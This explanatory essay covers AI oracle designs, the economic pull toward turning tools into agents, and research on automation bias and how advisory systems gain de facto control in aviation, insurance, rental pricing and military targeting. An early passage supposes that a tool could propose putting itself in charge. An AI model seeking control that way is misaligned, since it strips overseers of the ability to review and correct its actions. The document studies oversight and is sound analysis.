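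Such errors are welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. But the design would not have saved the cancer patients. The hospital trained its model on records from before anyone used it, so the predictions already described what would happen if nobody read them, and the harm came from how the hospital acted on them.

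Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone has read the answer, it no longer describes the world they are in. If the oracle is asked instead for a prediction that stays true after publication, several answers may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. Both 10% and 90% would come true, because the first would scare investors off and the second would attract them, so whatever chooses between the two answers also determines the company's chances. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range calculated by a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice. In simple cases the range runs from the outcome with no forecast to the stable point, which is 6% to 10% for the bank's customers. A loan officer who saw that range would at least learn that the forecast affects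 the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Many narrow systems, such as classifiers, already work this way because they can output only fixed labels. A short list prevents elaborate persuasion, but the designers also have to consider combinations of answers, because two oracles with 32 permitted answers each can jointly send 1,024 different messages. A short list also doesn't limit what people do with an answer, so a radar program that can output only "missile" or "no missile" could still start a war.

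Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most developed recent proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers after deployment. Under their assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated errors. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Those exclusions are sensible because the proposal is aimed at hidden goals, but honest mistakes are the main danger from most narrow systems.

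### The pressure to remove the person

Gwern argues that even if tools are safer, people will tend to turn them into agents, first for economic reasons. If a person takes up half of a trading system's decision time, better software can at most double the system's speed. Once the software is good enough, the person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 their own mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were losing games. Google has already switched its data-centre cooling AI from giving advice to controlling the cooling.

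Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A program that can choose which experiment to run next may need far less data than one that must accept whatever it receives. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns average performance at the task, not the worst case.

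In a related argument, *Tools want to become agents* suggests that the best plan a tool could propose might be to put the tool itself in charge. This applies only to systems with a wide range of outputs. An infusion model that outputs one number cannot propose such a plan, though the hospital's managers could still propose giving the model control.

Drexler thinks the economic pressure for direct control depends on the decision. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, a delay of a second may be fatal or expensive, so competition favours direct control. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that could make an excellent choice could instead offer a person several excellent options. By Gwern's own arithmetic, the gain from removing a reviewer depends on how much of the total time the review takes. A drug company that spends years on clinical trials saves almost no time by cutting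 the hour a chemist takes to approve a molecule.

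## How well people catch wrong recommendations

The case for withholding direct control from an AI assumes that reviewers reject harmful advice often enough. For example, having a chemist spend an hour reviewing each molecule protects patients only if the chemist rejects some of the toxic ones. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this assumption by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

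Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, like a nurse who types in 90 millilitres an hour because the screen shows 90. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, like a nurse who overlooks falling blood pressure because the model has not recommended a new rate. Gated execution gives the reviewer a chance to prevent errors of commission, because each order waits until the reviewer approves or refuses it. It does little to prevent errors of omission, because the reviewer is consulted only when the system proposes an order.

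### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right. The same screen therefore showed everything the students needed to catch the aid's mistakes.

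Of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or 41%, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

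Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. But on the 12 events where the aid failed, they got only about 5.6 right, against 11.8 for students without it. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would install the aid without noticing that it had halved performance on the events where people had to catch its mistakes.

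Excessive trust doesn't explain these results very well. The aided students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability: they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives some of Skitka's other explanations: people look for the option that takes the least thought, and they make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

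The participants were students with several things to do at once, but professionals made a similar error in a related simulation. Airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

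### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose system that the trial used for this one narrow task. Half the doctors had access to unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

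The doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, which suggests an even larger effect on those who read the bad advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

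*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared how accurately people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. On the figures for all participants, an AI that was right in only 27% of cases would still raise average accuracy slightly, so an average gain can hide the harm done when the AI is wrong.

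Two experiments compared people with different amounts of experience reading medical scans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

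| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the aneurysm study, false findings did not change how often the most experienced readers rated a scan normal. But each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings, and in the mammogram study even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helps, but a hospital can't assume that a senior doctor will catch a wrong recommendation.

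### Losing the skill to check

People may also lose skill when they work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the system, and measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

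The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may simply have become used to waiting for the system to mark polyps and searched less actively when it was off. Either way, the result fits Bainbridge's warning that people who supervise automation become worse at the work itself. Such a decline matters most for errors of omission, when the system fails to mark a polyp and the doctor has to find it unaided.

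### Large errors and obvious errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that reviewers were better at catching small errors than large ones. They recruited 292 people in Zurich, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 high-school students, participants saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged and 184 could adjust it first.

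The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for participants who could adjust the recommendation and 17.4 for those who could not, though the first group felt more confident in its answers. Sele and Chugunova also looked at the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. When they adjusted a recommendation, they moved the bad ones by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the better ones by 11.3.

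This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reviewers will at least catch the worst errors, but the large errors in this experiment were hard to see. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and never learned how accurate their earlier answers were, so they couldn't tell a student who did far worse than the facts suggested from one who did as expected. The experiment shows that a large error is no easier to catch than a small one when nothing the reviewer can see reveals it, so it doesn't show that a nurse is more likely to accept a rate of 90 millilitres an hour than a rate of 14.

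*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors responded to errors they could recognise, in a setting very close to the infusion example. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw a dose that supposedly came from an AI, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give it automatically. For two of the six patients, the dose shown was dangerously high or low.

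The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. For another 9%, they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose too. The nurse then followed a script to try to talk some of them out of their decisions, and succeeded only 5% of the time. The doctors did much better than the students in the flight simulator, but they had no time pressure, had already chosen their own dose, and faced extreme errors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have inflated the detection rate. Even under these conditions, 17% of the unsafe doses would have gone ahead if the doctors had not consulted a senior colleague.

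The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. People can therefore trust a system too little in general and still follow it when it is wrong.

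### Social workers who could see more than the score

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In the United States, social workers have to decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Some counties give the social workers a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that predicts whether a child will enter foster care.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault in one such tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The software had miscalculated the inputs for some families, so workers saw wrong scores, which the researchers could compare with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes this to the workers'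 access to the county's data systems, where they could look up the family's correct history. Nobody planted these errors for a test, so the result is better evidence about real work than most experiments provide.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in which teams of social workers could consult a score for some families but not for others. The workers still made the decisions, and they consulted the score in at least 73% of those where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 29% lower among children whose cases had a score, although the teams investigated the same share of families. Children whom the teams chose not to investigate also came to less harm, which suggests that the teams were choosing better.

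The workers achieved this by using their own judgement alongside the score, which summarised a family's past records. The teams' written notes show that workers who had the score paid more attention to what it left out, such as new details in the latest call and which adult had custody. They also recognised that some children with high scores were at low risk. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule requiring investigation above a certain score would probably not have done better, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, and their estimates of its performance are imprecise. The trial measured the combined result of good and bad scores, so it does not show how often workers caught the wrong ones.

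Social workers in Douglas County, Colorado, took much less notice of a similar score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. Teams discussed each case before looking at the score. If the score agreed with their decision, they accepted it. If it disagreed, they usually discounted it, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or did not account for a recent divorce. These objections were often reasonable, because the score did not use any information from the latest report. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, and the researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

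A score in Douglas County could hardly have done much damage if wrong or much good if correct. The workers also never questioned a score that agreed with them, so nobody would have caught a mistake that the team and the tool both made.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Discretion can make decisions worse as well as better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who use advice from an algorithm to decide whether to release defendants before trial. These decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes.

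Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A judge who overrides at random rejects good recommendations at the same rate as bad ones. The other 10% of judges, who had the same formal power to refuse advice, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* notes that the data come from a single US city, so the 90% figure may not apply elsewhere.

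### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared the policies with evidence on how people perform, and argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often introduce their own biases.

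Green adds that an oversight rule can do harm even when the reviewer changes nothing. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected, because having a reviewer seems to make it safe. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to examine the proposal.

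The best reply to this critique is that the evidence is mixed. The social workers in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores, and those in Grimon and Mills's trial used a score to protect children. Even weak review can be worth having. The students in the flight simulator refused about a third of the wrong instructions, whereas a system with direct control would have carried out all of them.

But this reply assumes that agencies would use the system even without a reviewer. If an agency would have rejected the algorithm without one, the fair comparison is with no algorithm, and a reviewer who misses two-thirds of its errors looks much worse. Green's proposal also leaves room for the successes, because an agency with evidence like Grimon and Mills's could present it. Green seems to be right about who should have to prove that oversight works. Some reviewers have been alert and others passive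 in the same kind of job with similar tools, so a rule that merely requires a reviewer gives little assurance.

### What helps people notice errors

Of the factors that might help people catch wrong recommendations, access to independent information has the strongest support. The Allegheny workers could look up the correct records, and the better judges seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked. Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the model's inputs and made its predictions worse. But information helps only if people look at it. The students in the flight simulator ignored accurate gauges a few centimetres from the wrong instruction. In Festor and colleagues' study, eye-tracking showed that doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor any more often.

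The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying images of fictitious tissue samples.

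In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further off. The experiment had too few usable cases for a proper statistical test, so these results are only suggestive.

A hospital might also ask reviewers to decide for themselves before they see the recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 people who judged from witness statements whether a defendant was likely to be guilty. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.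 But when the first group saw the wrong assessment and could change their verdict, only 43% got it right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong answer, while 58 gave the right verdict and 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt. A compromise like this could be dangerous with an infusion pump. A nurse who distrusts the model's rate of 90 and enters 45 has overridden the model, but the lower rate may still kill the patient.

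The evidence on feedback is more indirect. Sele and Chugunova's participants and the bail judges could not fully learn from their mistakes, and both groups performed poorly, but these studies did not compare reviewers with and without feedback. Outside pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

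### Why the override rate says little

Organisations often know how frequently their staff depart from a system's advice. That number combines two very different kinds of override:

overall override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. Premise 2 depends on d.

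If a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and nurses override 50, the override rate is 5%. The nurses may have caught all 20 errors and rejected 30 correct recommendations, or caught no errors and rejected 50 correct recommendations. When errors are rare, the override rate mostly reflects how reviewers treat correct recommendations.

A low override rate doesn't measure how well people catch wrong recommendations. Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite research showing that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all classifications and the 18% only the high-risk ones, so we can't use them to calculate how often officials corrected a wrong one. The low override rate is still a reason to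 investigate how often they do.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right.

The difference is even greater in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of tissue samples. In 477 readings, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it. In only 12 readings (0.2%), the pathologist was right without the AI but made the same mistake as the AI when using it.

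However, the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and in 93 of those, or 78%, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the AI did not cause the mistake, but the pathologist did not catch the AI's error either. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. In at least 12 of these, or 31%, the pathologist ended up with the AI's wrong answer. A hospital that looked only at the 0.2% would think the AI hardly ever misled its pathologists, but the figure may be low just because the AI was rarely wrong.

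## How advisory systems came to control decisions

A reviewer can see that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. An employer may require staff to comply or penalise those who refuse, and software can make accepting a recommendation much quicker than rejecting it. The argument for withholding direct control therefore needs its third premise, that the organisation leaves the person free to refuse. Without that freedom, an advisory system can gain de facto control, where its output determines the result in nearly every case even though a person formally decides.

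Organisations have let this happen in several ways. Sometimes they did it on purpose, and in aviation it made flying safer.

### A rule that pilots must follow the computer

Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which is conventional software without machine learning. It picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and altitude, and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision looks likely within about half a minute, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that the crews receive opposite instructions. On most aircraft the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, so the output is advisory.

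On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. Both aircraft descended, because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who soon repeated his instruction. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first call, and all 71 people on board died.

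Germany's accident investigators found failures on the ground as well. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had shut down the main telephone lines and part of the system that warns of conflicts. The controller also didn't know what instructions TCAS had issued to the crews. In their 2004 report, the investigators also criticised the international rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller.

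Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, and the TCAS plan was for one aircraft to climb while the other descended. A TCAS instruction is normally to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, so two aircraft that start at the same height and follow their instructions are 1,000 feet apart after 20 seconds. If the crew told to climb descends at the same rate as the other aircraft, the gap stays at zero.

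The Tupolev crew's freedom to refuse the advice was therefore part of the danger, because their refusal made the Boeing crew's correct response fatal. A similar collision had nearly happened over Japan in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They avoided another airliner only by a violent last-second manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

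After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

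The case for the rule is strong, although two incidents can't show how many collisions it has prevented. TCAS updates about once a second and alerts both crews at the same time, while a controller watches a slower radar display and has to speak to each crew in turn. Its outputs are also few and modest. A wrong advisory can still cause an accident, for example if a transponder reports a false altitude, but a pilot with a few seconds to decide has little chance of detecting the error. In these conditions, a reviewer who second-guesses the system is likely to add risk.

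### Targets and penalties at naviHealth

A company can also get staff to follow a system without ordering them to. The best-documented dispute about this concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital.

More than half of the people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, get their benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. When a patient on one of these plans needs to recover in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, the insurer first decides whether to pay for admission and later when to stop paying. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used naviHealth to manage such care since 2019 and bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

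UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which people make every decision. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other health professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide by Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for care. Even on this account, nH Predict has some influence over when coverage ends, because a short estimate can bring forward the first review that might end it, although the coordinator can choose a later date.

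The health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's case managers had much less freedom. The company set them a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to less than 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' (2024) summary of the reporting. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physicians deferred to the algorithm. Employees who strayed from the predictions could lose their jobs, according to the reporters' account for the Online Journalism Awards. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide.

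A target of 1% would leave little room for clinical judgement. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 16.6 days each. That is 332 days in total, and 1% of it is 3.3 days. If one patient needs four extra days, the manager misses the target unless another patient leaves early. The manager could know that the prediction was wrong for that patient and still have a strong reason to follow it.

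The figure of 16.6 days comes from records that Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, obtained of a real case. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, and two days later the patient received a denial of payment. This seems to conflict with the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool, but the patient's insurer was another company, Security Health Plan. The director also said that the patient had recovered sufficiently, so the records don't show which consideration decided the case.

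Statistics on denials cannot settle the matter either. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several kinds of automation. The report did not separate the effect of software from that of human decisions. UnitedHealthcare told Fierce Healthcare that the findings misrepresented its clinical practices.

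Patients who appeal a denial usually win. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, so the 97% may not reflect the tool's error rate. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than people who don't, and across all the insurers in the review, patients appealed only 18% of denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for the reversals. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent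 reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool in place of physicians to deny coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left open whether the tool decides coverage, but it required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about the care at issue. Those records should show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the tool.

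The case is still far from a verdict. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected policyholders, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against claims that customers had overpaid for their insurance, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

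### Defaults and automatic acceptance at RealPage

The company that sells an advisory system may put pressure on its users too. RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords every day. Some of its products use models to predict how likely prospective tenants are to apply and current tenants are to renew. The landlord's staff can accept or reject each price.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it helped competing landlords keep rents high. Much of the case concerned the software's use of landlords' confidential data in its recommendations to their competitors. But the department also alleged that RealPage made recommended prices easy to accept and more time-consuming to decline, and pushed clients to turn on a setting that accepted them automatically. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) summarises a further allegation that RealPage's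 pricing advisers impeded landlords' employees who tried to reject recommendations. According to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, the plaintiffs claim that clients accept the recommendations most of the time. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that staff lacked a choice, because they may have thought the prices were good.

The automatic setting, Auto Accept, puts a recommended rent into effect without anyone approving it, as long as the rent falls within certain limits. The software has direct control over those rents, although the landlord can still turn the setting off. The same product can therefore be advisory in one building and have direct control in another.

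RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts the use of competitors' confidential data and also deals with the freedom to refuse:

- RealPage may not offer Auto Accept unless each user sets its limits individually, including the largest permitted rise or fall in rent.
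- Its software may not prohibit, discourage or impede a user's rejection of a price.
- RealPage may not reward users for accepting prices, or reward its own staff for getting users to accept them.

RealPage also accepted three years of outside monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, reported that North Carolina's own case was still active at the time.

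These terms come unusually close to writing the third premise into a legal order, but they leave two gaps. The first is that they let landlords choose how wide the limits on Auto Accept are. If a landlord allowed increases of 1% a day with no limit on the total, the software could raise a vacant apartment's rent by about 35% in 30 days. Boeing made a similar mistake when it limited the size of each MCAS command but not the total.

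The second gap is that the restrictions apply to RealPage and not to the landlord as an employer. A property company can still tell its leasing staff to accept every price, and the judgment expressly lets it keep records of why they rejected one. A manager could use those records to find bad recommendations, but also to identify and punish employees who disagree. Restrictions like these would not have addressed the pressure STAT reported at naviHealth, because that pressure came from the reviewers' own employer.

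### Volume and haste in military targeting

Reviewers may be allowed to reject a system's recommendation but have too little time to find grounds for doing so. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel's army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war. They said that after a sample check found the system right about 90% of the time, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying evidence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

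The army denies this account and says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and says analysts must examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules. The army officers who dispute this description are anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system.

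If the reported figures are right, the review could hardly have worked. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target was a man would catch the error if the system had picked out a woman, but not if it had picked out a man who was not a militant.

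Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared decision support systems with autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Once activated, an autonomous weapon has direct control and selects and attacks targets by itself, whereas a decision support system is advisory. Blanchard and Bruun therefore recommend different precautions for each. For autonomous weapons, they recommend limits on target types, area and duration, and ways for an operator to stop the weapon. For decision support systems, they focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output.

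Decision support can also affect more of the process than an autonomous weapon does. The weapon acts only in carrying out an attack, whereas advice can shape the list of targets, the choice of weapon and the assessment of damage afterwards. An officer who checks a ranked list may never see the people or places that the software ranked low. Blanchard and Bruun warn that someone who relies too heavily on such a system can end up passively approving its recommendations.

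They also doubt that weapons fall neatly into two categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Switching it from gated execution to direct control requires no change to the missile or the radar. An inspector would have to check that day's settings and orders to find out which arrangement applies.

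The main US policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, online in July 2026, describes it as the policy that governs autonomy in US weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks. The directive covers weapon systems, so a program that only produces a list of suspects would probably not need this review, even if officers approved every name on the list.

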